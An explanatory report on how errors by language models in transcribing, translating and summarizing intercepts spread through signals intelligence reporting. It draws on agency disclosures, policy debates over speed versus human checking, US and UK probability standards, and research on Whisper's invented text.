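# How language model summarization and translation errors spread through intelligence reporting

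## How an intercept becomes a report, and where language models come in

Signals intelligence is intelligence that governments draw from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The National Security Agency (NSA) does most of this work for the United States, and the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) does it for the United Kingdom. An intercept is a communication, such as a phone call, radio exchange, email or text message, that an agency collects without the participants' knowledge. Very often it is not in English.

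The commanders and ministers who act on an intercept almost never hear or read the original. They get a version that linguists, reporting officers and analysts have produced in several steps. Software has helped with some of those steps since the early 2000s, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now help with nearly all of them. The models translate, summarize and draft in fluent prose, and some work directly from audio. They also leave things out, get words wrong and sometimes state a guess as a fact. How such an error affects a decision depends on whether it survives the later steps and in what form.

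### From the phone call to the briefing

An invented intercept makes the steps easier to follow. No real case lies behind it. A man says to a friend on the phone, in a language other than English:

> My cousin heard that a delivery may come on Thursday, if the road opens.

The man's statement is uncertain in several ways. He is passing on what his cousin heard from somebody he does not name, so he is at least two people away from whoever knows. "May" means the delivery might not arrive even if the road opens, and the road might stay shut. He also does not say whether the delivery is rifles, flour or something else.

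Engineers and collection managers first choose which links to tap and which numbers to look for. The agency then has the full recording of each intercepted call, including the voices and background sound, along with the time of the call. It collects far more calls than its staff can listen to, so it has to filter them. RUSI, a London defense think tank, listed filtering bulk material among the ways UK agencies could use AI. Older filters matched keywords, but a language model can read a rough transcript and rank calls by what people seem to be talking about. If it ranks an important call too low for anyone to hear, people at later stages have no way to notice the error.

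The next step is transcription, which turns speech into text in the original language. A linguist listening to the recording can replay a mumbled word or hear from the tone of voice that a speaker is joking, but someone who has only the transcript can't. Software was already doing some of this work, and making errors in it, before language models arrived. According to about:intel's *Will AI solve the "information overload" challenge for intelligence agencies?*, the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have long used speech recognition, machine translation and speaker identification in operations. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked from NSA show the agency working with GCHQ on such tools since the early 2000s, and NSA spent $34 million on research into language analytics in 2012.

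A linguist then translates the call in full or, if it does not seem to merit that, writes a gist, which is a short statement of what it says. The linguist still has the recording, and the English-speaking colleague who reads the result could ask for it but would not understand it. Just Security points out that earlier tools read each communication in isolation. A language model can use what it learned in training to interpret slang and allusion, which helps because people on the phone rarely spell things out. But if its training data links a certain road with smuggling, the model may give "delivery" a specific meaning when the speaker left it open.

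The single-source report is the first version that leaves the agency. It passes on what one source or intercept said, before analysts weigh it against others. A reporting officer writes it, usually from the translation, with the transcript and the linguist within reach. For the invented call, a careful report would read something like this:

> In a telephone call, an unidentified man said that his cousin had heard that a delivery might arrive on Thursday if the road opened. He did not say what the delivery was, which road he meant, or where his cousin had heard this.

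The report uses 43 words for a 14-word remark. A careful report of a vague remark is longer than the remark itself because the officer has to note what the speaker left out as well as what he said. A model can draft such a report from a transcript in seconds. But people mostly use models to shorten text, and an instruction to be brief encourages the model to cut the report's second sentence and half of its first.

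Analysts then write the analytic product, also called finished intelligence, which combines sources and states judgments for decision-makers. They compare the report about the cousin with satellite images, agents' reports and the local press, and in the United States they describe the quality of those sources under rules known as ICD 206. Most analysts see the single-source report but never the transcript. A model can condense the reports for them or draft the judgments. Finally, an official or a model shortens the product to a few lines or a few spoken minutes for a briefing. The minister being briefed doesn't see the original, and the person answering the minister's questions probably hasn't seen it either.

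Engineers call a series of stages like this, in which each stage works on the output of the one before, a pipeline. The cousin's remark is rewritten up to five times between the recording and the minister. Models may also remove stages. A system that goes straight from audio to an English summary produces no transcript for a linguist to correct unless someone asks for one. An analyst who questions a chatbot that searches thousands of translated calls may get an answer without a reporting officer writing a report.

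### Omission, mistranslation, overconfident wording

An omission is a fact or qualification that is in the source but missing from the output. "A delivery may come on Thursday" omits both the cousin and the road. The sentence is accurate, so a reader who has only the output will find nothing wrong with it. Someone has to check it against the whole original to catch the error. Some omissions are deliberate, since a gist is meant to leave out detail that a full translation would keep. An omission is an error if the missing part would have changed what the reader believes or does.

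A mistranslation gives the text a meaning it did not have in the original. Suppose the man is speaking German and uses the word "wenn", which can mean "if" or "when". If he meant "if the road opens", a translator who writes "when the road opens" has turned a condition into an expected event. The translator can tell which he meant only from the rest of the conversation or from knowledge of the road.

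Overconfident wording states a claim more firmly than the source did. It usually results from dropping a hedge, a word or phrase that marks uncertainty, such as "may", "reportedly" or "he thinks". "A delivery will come on Thursday" is a plain example. "A delivery is expected on Thursday" is subtler because it sounds cautious but still implies that somebody expects the delivery, which nobody on the phone said. The categories overlap: a dropped "may" is also an omission, and translating "if" as "when" is a mistranslation that makes the claim overconfident. Overconfidence still needs its own name because it can occur even when every fact in the sentence is unchanged.

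Hallucination is a different failure, in which a model's output contains content that its source material does not support. An example is "An arms delivery will come by truck on Thursday", when the call mentions neither arms nor a truck. Language models are best known for this failure. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, had it in mind when he advised treating them as a "crazy, drunk friend", as Bajak (2024) reports in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*. Strictly speaking, the call does not support the word "will" either, but it is more useful to class that as overconfident wording, which changes how firmly the output states something in the source, and to keep "hallucination" for new content. A reviewer can detect the hallucination by searching the transcript for "arms" and not finding it. This check does not work for an omission,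 because the summary contains no word to look up.

### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence agencies have formal rules about overconfidence because of past failures. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, the US Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring evaluators to check whether intelligence products express uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out the detailed US rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later technical amendments. In the UK, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post within the Joint Intelligence Organisation, maintains standards for a community of more than 1,700 analysts. The British scale for expressing probability, known as the probability yardstick, appears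 in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

Both scales tie ordinary words to ranges of probability. ICD 203 has two sets of terms and requires analysts to use one of them. An analyst who mixes the sets must add a note that the terms mean the same thing.

| ICD 203 terms (first set / second set) | ICD 203 range | UK yardstick term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
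| almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10% to about 20% |
| unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25% to about 35% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| likely / probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55% to about 75% |
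| very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80% to about 90% |
| almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The two scales are similar but not interchangeable, and neither has a term for certainty. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The American bands share their edges, so 20% belongs to two of them. The British bands have gaps between them, so an analyst whose estimate is 22%, or exactly 50%, has to choose the band above or the band below.

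Both systems also ask for analytic confidence, which newcomers regularly confuse with likelihood. Likelihood is how probable the analyst thinks the delivery is, and analytic confidence is how good the analyst's grounds are for that estimate. Someone who tosses an ordinary coin can give even odds on heads with high confidence. An analyst who gives even odds on the delivery because there is nothing to go on except the cousin should report low confidence. Under ICD 203, analysts should indicate and explain both, but a product must not state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The correct form takes two sentences: "A delivery will probably arrive on Thursday. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one remark, made at second hand."

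The American rules are vaguer about confidence than about likelihood. A National Intelligence University research paper, which ODNI (2024) released under freedom of information law and which covers the position up to April 2019, criticizes the directive for never defining the confidence levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but disagreed about what earns each. All of them put the quality of sources first, but some also counted assumptions or the chance of deception, and most products seemed to default to "moderate". The paper also shows that likelihood and confidence are not independent. It gives the example of analysts calling an invasion almost certain while stating low confidence, which it considers nonsensical because thin evidence cannot support a probability close to 100%.

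British practice is more explicit. Analysts rate their confidence as High, Moderate or Low with an evaluation tool that covers the information base, the rigor of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. A short statement with the rating explains where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

These scales apply to analytic products, near the end of the pipeline. ICD 203 governs analytic products, and PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* ties the yardstick to people who combine sources. The man on the phone isn't using either scale, and his "may" appears on neither. The British guidance also steers analysts away from sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because they imply a judgment without stating one. He talks in sentences like these, so the linguist and the reporting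 officer have to keep his vague conditional, and the analyst has to avoid offering it as a judgment. If a model translates "may" as "is likely to", it has made an analytic judgment during translation. A trained reader further along will take "likely" to mean at least 55%, with no reason to suspect that the probability came from the translation.

### What the agencies have disclosed

There is little public information about how much of this work language models do, and a good part of it concerns material other than intercepts. Defense One (2023) reported that in September 2023 General Paul Nakasone, then NSA's director, said his agency used artificial intelligence "primarily within our signals intelligence mission". That may not have included language models, because speech recognition and older translation software also count as AI.

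The best-documented American tool is the CIA's Osiris, and the detailed accounts of it date from 2024. Bajak reported in May 2024 that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it. Osiris wrote annotated summaries and had a chatbot for follow-up questions. It ran on several commercial models, which Mulchandani would not name, and worked only on open-source material, meaning unclassified information that is public or for sale. Mulchandani declined to say whether the CIA used generative AI for anything major on classified networks. Ewbank (2024), in a paper for the Aspen Institute, wrote that the agency also used AI for translation and transcription, but did not link those uses to language models.

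On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described AI "coworkers" that the agency plans to build into its analysts' software. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). A model would then be helping to write the sentences to which ICD 203 applies. Ellis also said that the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and that it had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The projects included language translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

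Accounts differ on how much people were involved in producing that report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as the work of a machine with no human involvement, and The Decoder, citing Politico, called it fully autonomous. Defense One, whose reporter covered the speech, wrote only that the agency had used AI to generate it. Nobody has made public what the report was about, whether it drew on intercepts, or whether a person reviewed it before it went to readers. The safest interpretation is that the CIA has tried using a machine to draft a whole report, with an unknown amount of human checking.

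In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA director John Ratcliffe (2026) spoke of "widespread adoption of AI" and said the agency would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went, since no approach was free of risk. He added that good intelligence would always need good judgment and that only people could decide which path to follow. His remarks leave the final decision to a person but do not specify how many people will remain involved in the earlier steps.

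NSA matters more for intercepts, and it has disclosed less. On August 27 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to "all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say which ones it uses. Kosiba also promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" the models' output, but in context he was talking about compliance with surveillance law and internal rules, not the accuracy of translations. A reviewer can confirm that an agency was entitled to collect and use a call without checking whether the speaker said "if" or "when". Anthropic's Mythos is the only model that press reports name as being at NSA, and it is there on an experimental basis to test network defenses and find weaknesses in foreign networks, not to translate or summarize intercepts.

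NSA seems to want to work faster. Its cybersecurity chief said in September that AI would make work that takes days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Days later, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) cited unnamed sources on a rapid restructuring that gives AI its own center and aims to get intelligence to battlefields sooner. Neither article discusses accuracy, but if reports have to go out sooner, the time a linguist might spend replaying a recording is an obvious thing to cut.

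British agencies have disclosed even less. In November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an account of their use of AI pieced together from leaked documents, procurement notices and cautious public statements. The strongest evidence is a 2024 joint statement by the then heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign human intelligence service, who said that their agencies used AI for tasks "from summarisation to ideation". This is direct evidence that the agencies use AI to summarize, but not that they use it to summarize intercepts, which in Britain are mainly GCHQ's responsibility. The group had to infer the use of AI for translation. In a companion report it concluded that UK agencies are "likely" using AI to summarize and translate, which is plausible, but it acknowledged relying on limited public information and on assumptions drawn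 from other countries and from what the tools can do.

There is better evidence that British officials anticipated the problem. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) from CETaS, a research center at the Alan Turing Institute. The study examined how to communicate "AI-enriched" intelligence to senior decision-makers without losing rigor or reliability, and drew on seven months of interviews and other primary research inside government. That the agencies commissioned this work suggests they had plans to use the technology.

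None of these officials named a language model that works on intercepts, gave an error rate for one, or said how often a linguist checks its output against the recording. Journalists have described the Israeli military's use of models on intercepted Arabic in more detail than any public source has described American or British use. The inspectors general of the Defense Department and NSA reported in October 2022 on how NSA was integrating AI into signals intelligence. The ACLU (2024), the American civil liberties organization, noted in a March 2024 records request that the government had not released that report even in declassified form. Outsiders who want to know how often a model turns "may" into "will" therefore have to rely on public experiments, which use texts other than intercepts and models the agencies may not use.

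## Three views on letting models summarize and translate intelligence

Most people have taken a position without waiting for error rates. Some officials want the agencies to adopt language models now and hold people responsible for the results. Skeptics want agencies to keep machine text out of their reporting unless a qualified person has checked it against the original. Others, mostly analysts and researchers close to the agencies, would allow models under standards rewritten to cover them. Nearly all of these people were writing about buying software, choosing targets or drafting finished intelligence rather than about intercepts, and their arguments may not apply to a phone call in Arabic.

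### Adopt now and keep people accountable

The case for speed starts from the volume of material analysts face. William Burns, then director of the CIA, wrote that they needed models able to "digest mammoth amounts of open-source and clandestinely acquired information", as Fortune (2024) reported. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, drew a similar lesson from its April 2026 conference. Its summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, says that the side that processes data best now wins, rather than the side that collects the most. Neither described the (problem) as one of omission, but it can be described that way, since everything in a recording that nobody plays is missing from the reporting.

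An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose an agency records 10,000 calls a day, ten of them matter, and its linguists have time for 500. If they pick calls at random, they will hear an important one about every two days. Now suppose a model gists all 10,000, recognizes nine of the ten important calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The model's false alarms outnumber its correct finds by eleven to one, but the linguists have only about 109 flagged calls to replay, and they hear nine important calls a day. Real linguists do not pick at random, so the real gain would be smaller, but a fairly inaccurate model can be worth having if a person replays what it flags.

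Ratcliffe spent much of his June 2026 speech on the harm caused by delay. Before he became director, he said, the CIA could take 24 months to acquire a new technology for the whole agency and at least nine more to assess its security, by which time it was out of date. He wants to complete most purchases within six months and said the agency would not "make perfect the enemy of good". He did not mention translation or intercepts.

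The Pentagon is blunter. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" in the AI strategy issued on January 9 by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means roughly how well a model does what its users intend. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Officials must measure how fast they deploy systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions. He also ordered benchmarks for "objectivity" in a passage about ideological tuning, but he did not require officials to measure how often systems make errors.

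The strategy covers everything from drone swarms to office software but does not discuss translating intercepts. It matters here because NSA is part of the department. Hegseth gave no figures for either of the risks he compared. David Elsen, of the intelligence staff at US Indo-Pacific Command, made the same comparison at the SCSP conference, and the conference summary gives no figures either. Both men may be right, especially in a war, where a late warning can be worthless. But Ratcliffe's promise to correct course works only for errors that somebody notices. If a gist drops "if the road opens" and no one replays the call, the agency will not know there is an error to correct.

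Officials who favor speed still see a role for people. Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the planned AI coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts", though he also expects the agency to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade, according to Defense One. The size of the human role is less clear. In its report on Ratcliffe's speech, Insurance Journal (2026) noted that guidelines on AI tools did not directly specify how much human involvement their use would require. In targeting, a person currently takes the first step, but the journal also reported that the Pentagon's revised principles would let AI begin an action while a person monitors it.

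A more detailed plan for accountability comes from practitioners whose readers include finance chiefs and shipping managers as well as governments. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, which they published in The Cipher Brief in 2026, proposes that software collect, sort and flag material in bulk while analysts accept or challenge what it flags. The system would store each item's provenance, meaning where it came from and what people or machines did to it, and would preserve every judgment exactly as the analyst made it so that somebody can score it later. One possible measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gave the cousin's delivery a 70% chance would score 0.09 if it arrived and 0.49 if it did not.

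These writers would leave judgment to people because, they argue, a model can reason fluently without giving a reliable account of why it reached a conclusion. They also acknowledge that their method does not yet have a long track record. The method would help less with a mistranslation than with a bad forecast. The stored record might show that a machine turned the man's "wenn" into "when", but an analyst who reads no German would have no reason to challenge it.

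### Check the original first

The skeptics make separate arguments about prose, language and human attention. None of them states the full rule about checking originals, but together their arguments seem to require at least that rule.

Sean Barnes, a retired CIA officer who taught tradecraft, reviewed the book *Language Machines* for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. In the review, which has the same title, Barnes (2026) argued that models produce text that "deceives through its very polish". Analysts learn to evaluate a source by asking who wrote something and why. They can ask whether the cousin had a motive to lie about the delivery, but if a model added the word "arms" to the summary, nobody had a motive and the usual questions don't help. Barnes also thinks that people's errors follow patterns that analysts can study and counter, while a model's biases come from training data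 that nobody can fully trace.

Barnes concluded that agencies cannot trust language models with finished intelligence. He would let analysts use them for brainstorming and for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking one's own argument, provided they document the use and check that no machine text has ended up in critical judgments. His position is hard to reconcile with Ellis's plan, announced weeks later, for AI to help draft key judgments. Barnes and the practitioners writing in The Cipher Brief agree that a model cannot reliably show how it reached its answer, but Barnes would respond by restricting the tool, while the practitioners would build a better record of what people did with it.

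*The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs*, a June 2026 article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, covers translation, which Barnes did not, and argues for training more military linguists. According to the article, Swahili has too little training data despite its 200 million speakers, and Uzbek lacks military vocabulary for a model to learn. Speech is harder still. Software that recognized about 95% of Mandarin tones in isolation recognized only 80% in continuous speech. Even a correct translation can lose information. Arabic has separate words for the landing of a plane and the landing of a boat, but English does not, so a translator who writes "landing" may leave a coastguard unsure which one is meant.

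The article's evidence is uneven. One of its examples of dangerous machine translation comes from the Bosnian War, about two decades before Google switched to neural translation in 2016, and it treats today's models as no better at words with several meanings, which is hard to believe. More interesting is its citation of the head of the language school in Israel's Intelligence Corps, who said in 2025 that the war in Gaza had shown how wrong it was to believe technology could replace people in language work. The Israeli military planned to recruit more linguists. The head of a language school has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but also works for a military that has used language models on intercepted Arabic.

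Heidy Khlaaf focuses on the human who reviews a model's output. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and used to work on the safety of systems whose failure can kill people. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), she said that having a human in the loop is "typically not a very meaningful solution" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Her example was Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, with which the military hopes to select a thousand targets an hour. The military says that a cell of 20 people can replace an operation that once took 2,000. If those 20 people handled a thousand targets an hour, each would have 72 seconds per target, too little time to replay a long phone call or find a second source. Her argument is strongest under this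 kind of time pressure and weaker for a reporting officer who has an afternoon to check the output.

Khlaaf said in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* in August 2026 that militaries chain several AI systems together and that the flaws of each carry over into the next. She cited an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models on intercepted Arabic. In her account, a model mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone caught that mistake, but she doubts that operators in a hurry will always check.

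In a written statement, Khlaaf said that generative AI often achieves 50% accuracy, and she told PBS that Maven's rate had been as low as 30% in some situations. These percentages mean little without knowing the task. Finding a vehicle in a satellite image is a different problem from translating a sentence, and neither figure measures how often a current model mistranslates an intercept. Her argument about reviewers does not depend on these figures, because if people rarely check, errors get through even when the error rate is small.

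Khlaaf goes well beyond asking for a check and questions whether these models belong in military decisions at all. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute article, checking can be too slow for a military campaign because machine translations can need as many as three corrections per sentence. An agency that corrects everything therefore gives up much of the speed it wanted. Linguists are also scarce. In 2016 the three British armed services together had fewer than 500 people with professional proficiency in a foreign language. The article recommends training more, but that takes years, and in the meantime a strict checking rule would leave many calls unreported.

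The rule allows the arrangement in the invented example, where a model flags 109 calls and linguists replay them. The dispute is over reports that include a gist of a recording nobody has played.

### Use models under rewritten standards

The reformers accept that models will be part of the work but object to using them under rules written only for people. Gerald McMahon, a senior US government intelligence analyst, made this case during a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) examines what a tool would have to do for an analyst using it to meet two of the nine tradecraft standards in ICD 203. The tool would need to cite source documents that the analyst can open, mark the exact words it took from them, and keep facts separate from its own characterizations.

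McMahon gives the example of a surveillance report on a suspected spy. The team saw a driver go through stop lights, travel the wrong way down a one-way street and pull over. A summary that says the man drove "evasively" may be right, but it turns three observations into a judgment about his intentions. He might have been lost or drunk. McMahon would let the tool suggest evasion if it also listed what the team saw and cited a source for reading that behavior as evasive. This approach is harder to apply to a translated intercept, because the citation may lead to a transcript in a language the analyst cannot read.

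McMahon would amend ICD 203 to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgment and explain it. He also saw a problem with requiring them to disclose machine help, because an analyst may not know that a tool shaped the material before it arrived. A reader of a single-source report about the cousin cannot tell whether a linguist or a model wrote the English unless the report includes that information.

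SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), written with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute after workshops in Washington and Canberra, sides partly with the advocates of speed and urges the United States and Australia to act with more urgency. It recognizes that an agency that deploys AI may base decisions on analysis no person can verify, while one that holds back may miss a pattern only AI would have found. When a model's findings cannot be explained, the paper suggests treating the model as a source and judging its reliability on past performance, as a case officer would judge an informant. People would check randomly selected inputs or look for other sources that support the finding.

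An agency can use random checks to estimate how often its model errs, but it will miss most of the individual errors because most of the output goes unchecked. A track record also takes time to build. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release, so an agency may already have moved to a newer model by the time it knows how well the old one handles Pashto.

The British work focuses on what decision-makers are told. The CETaS study found that they were more willing to trust AI-enriched intelligence when other interpretable, non-AI sources supported it, according to a summary by techUK (2024), the British technology trade association. The decision-makers' technical knowledge varied greatly. CETaS recommended that PHIA, the body that maintains the probability yardstick, write guidance on communicating the uncertainty that AI adds, with standard terms for its limitations. Alexander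 Babuta, the center's director, called AI a critical tool that "introduces new dimensions of uncertainty", as DIGIT, a technology news site, reported. Standard caveats would help ministers who read them, but an analyst can attach one to a machine translation only if somebody has recorded that a machine produced it.

### The facts on which they differ

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how many false reports a commander should tolerate to get one early warning, but much of it is about testable facts.

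1. How often do machine transcription and translation change what a speaker said? The 2024 SCSP report lists foreign-language translation among the routine tasks that future systems would do on their own. The Foreign Policy Research Institute article treats translation as work for linguists. They could both be right about different material, say a Spanish email and an Uzbek radio call.

2. What do machine summaries leave out or overstate? The SCSP report considered document summarization well within the abilities of 2024 models. McMahon's "evasively" is the kind of error that could make that too generous.

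3. Do errors grow as text passes from stage to stage? Khlaaf thinks flaws feed into one another. A later stage might also correct an earlier one, for instance when an analyst compares the report with a satellite image.

4. Can a reader take a model's stated confidence at face value? Former officials and researchers differed on this at a University of Virginia conference, as NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026) records. Wayne McCool, a former senior intelligence executive, expected AI to help with confidence levels if experts integrate it properly. Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI warned that models are reluctant to reveal that they do not know an answer. This bears on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements turn out true.

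5. Do analysts and commanders catch the errors? Holding an analyst responsible does little good if the analyst had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake.

6. Do machine pipelines lose more than human ones? Barnes concedes that human analysts also see patterns that are not there, and the SCSP report warns that people who collate evidence by hand can miss a key piece. A machine's error rate is an argument against using it only if the alternative does better, and for many calls the alternative is that nobody listens.

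7. Are the existing rules and safeguards enough? Hegseth regards many requirements as obstacles, while McMahon and CETaS found gaps in the guidance. A new rule about final judgments may also do nothing for a "may" that disappeared in translation.

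## How often machine transcription and translation change what a speaker said

Researchers have reported rates of invented text in machine transcription from about 1% for research interviews to almost 90% for sound files with no speech. An intercepted call contains both speech and stretches without it, since people pause and put the phone down.

### What makes a phone call hard

Friends on the phone talk over each other and over traffic noise. They use dialect and slang, and leave out what the other person already knows. If they suspect someone is listening, they may also use code words. The examples in the table assume that the man in the invented call speaks German.

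| Difficulty | Typical error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the line | Lost negation | A crackle hides the "k" in "keine Lieferung" (no delivery), which leaves "eine Lieferung" (a delivery) |
| Dialect | Wrong meaning | In parts of Germany "viertel drei" means 2:15, but a listener from elsewhere may take it for 3:15 |
| Slang | Wrong sense of a word | "Kohle" means coal, but it is also slang for money |
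| Code words | Correct translation, wrong meaning | The two men have agreed to say "flour" when they mean ammunition |
| Missing context | Wrong referent | "Sie kommt" can mean that the delivery is coming or that a woman is |
| Several speakers | Wrong speaker | The friend asks "Thursday?" and the transcript has the man stating it |
| Mixed languages | Wrong sense of a word | "Gift" is German for poison, so a present becomes poison if the man was using the English word |
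| Pauses | Invented text | The man stops to think while a truck passes, and the transcript gains a sentence |

Hedges are just as easy to lose. Suppose the man signals doubt with "vielleicht" (perhaps), which German speakers often slur, and the transcription software misses it. The transcript still reads as a normal German sentence. The translation model then takes "wenn" to mean "when" rather than "if" and produces "My cousin heard that a delivery is coming on Thursday, when the road opens." The translation is grammatical and still attributes the claim to the cousin, but it turns a possible delivery into a planned one.

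### How the software chooses its words

Most of the studies of invented text involve Whisper, a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in September 2022. Whisper converts a recording into numbers that describe which pitches are loud at each moment. Its encoder condenses these numbers into a description of the sound, and its decoder writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the sound and the text so far, and usually picks the most probable. A language model translates in much the same way, but from text.

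The decoder predicts each word partly from the words before it, so it can keep producing text when the audio contains no usable information. It then produces words that tend to follow in its training data, which for Whisper was 680,000 hours of audio. According to *Calm-Whisper* (2025), this word-by-word procedure amplifies the tendency to produce plausible text unrelated to the recording.

The procedure also explains why readers can't tell from fluent output which word choices were doubtful. Suppose a model translating "wenn" gives "when" a probability of 51% and "if" 48%. It writes "when", and the sentence reads the same as it would if the probability were 99%. A linguist torn between the two might add a note, but standard output contains only the chosen word.

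Many speech translation systems are cascades, in which a recognizer writes a transcript and a separate model translates it. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) explains that a cascade can pass the recognizer's mistakes on to the translator and that it discards tone of voice. Newer models take in the audio directly. The researchers compared 22 systems of both kinds and some older ones, and found cascades the most reliable overall despite these drawbacks, although the best of the newer models matched or beat them in some conditions.

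### Sentences that nobody said

The best-known evidence of invented text is now old. In April and May 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper for *Careless Whisper* (2024). The recordings came from English-language interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran each recording twice, because invented text tends to change between runs while the transcription of real speech does not. They then compared the results with human transcripts and reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. In 187 recordings, or 1.4%, Whisper had added phrases or whole sentences that nobody spoke. The true rate may have been higher, because this method would miss an invention that was identical in both runs.

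About 38% of the affected transcripts contained something harmful, such as violence, made-up names or relationships, or false claims of authority. One speaker had said only that a boy was going to take an umbrella, but Whisper added several sentences, including a mention of a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people. *Calm-Whisper* argues that reviewers can recognize most such inventions and filter them out. This is plausible when reviewers know the speaker was in a research interview. If the recording were a call between two suspects, they might believe the line about the knife and translate it first.

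The 1.4% rate applies to recordings that averaged only ten seconds, and a call of a little over three minutes contains 20 stretches of that length. If inventions were equally likely in each stretch, about one call in four would contain at least one. But Koenecke and colleagues found more inventions where speakers left longer gaps, so a halting caller's transcript would contain many more than a fluent caller's.

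Whisper invents text much more often when there is no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3, a later version, produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. Much of it was harmless, such as applause markers, fillers and phrases typical of subtitles. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.88% for the same version on a different collection of sounds. These rates differ so much that an agency could not use either to predict how often the model would invent text from its own recordings.

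Word error rate, the usual measure of a speech recognizer, does not capture text the recognizer makes up when nobody is speaking. It is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a recording has no speech, the correct transcript has no words to divide by, so tests of word error rate leave the recording out. A vendor can therefore honestly quote an excellent rate for a system that often makes up sentences during silence.

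Aparin and colleagues found that Whisper's encoder already holds information that distinguishes recordings likely to trigger invented text. By adjusting those internal signals, they cut the rate of invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports a reduction of more than 80% by another method, with no loss of accuracy. The finding about the encoder may matter more to an agency than either reduction, because software could use it to flag doubtful passages for a linguist. Ordinary transcripts contain no such flags.

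### Noise, dialect and mixed languages

Papi and colleagues made the broadest comparison of speech translation under difficult conditions, using 16 collections of recordings and 13 language pairs. They scored the output mainly with software that estimates translation quality. The drops in score between conditions are informative, but a score of 66 does not mean that 34% of the sentences are wrong.

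Qwen3-Omni, one of the strongest systems in the test, scored 94 on clean, well-separated speech and 66 on clips from YouTube videos with background noise. Whisper paired with the language model Aya scored almost the same. Both tests ran from English into other languages, but NSA mostly needs translation into English. To test that direction, the researchers added noise to clean recordings. Ambient noise cut Whisper's score by about 13%, while a babble of other voices, like that on a call from a market or a crowded car, cut it by more than half.

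Their dialect test is unusually well controlled because the same 36 people read the same texts in Standard Mandarin and in their home dialects. Cascades lost between 32% and 49% of their score when the speakers switched to dialect. Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, the two best models that take in audio directly, lost 18% and 20%. The newer design does seem to help here, probably because a cascade's recognizer forces dialect into standard words and its translator has no access to the audio.

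No system was best at everything. On conversations that mixed Mandarin and English, Voxtral scored 79 and Qwen3-Omni scored 70. The choice of model also affected errors about who a speaker means. In sentences whose wording showed whether a person was a man or a woman, Whisper paired with the language model Gemma3 was 26% less accurate for women than for men. Whisper paired with a different translator, Tower+, did about 4% better for women. An agency that knows to test for this kind of error can change it by swapping one component.

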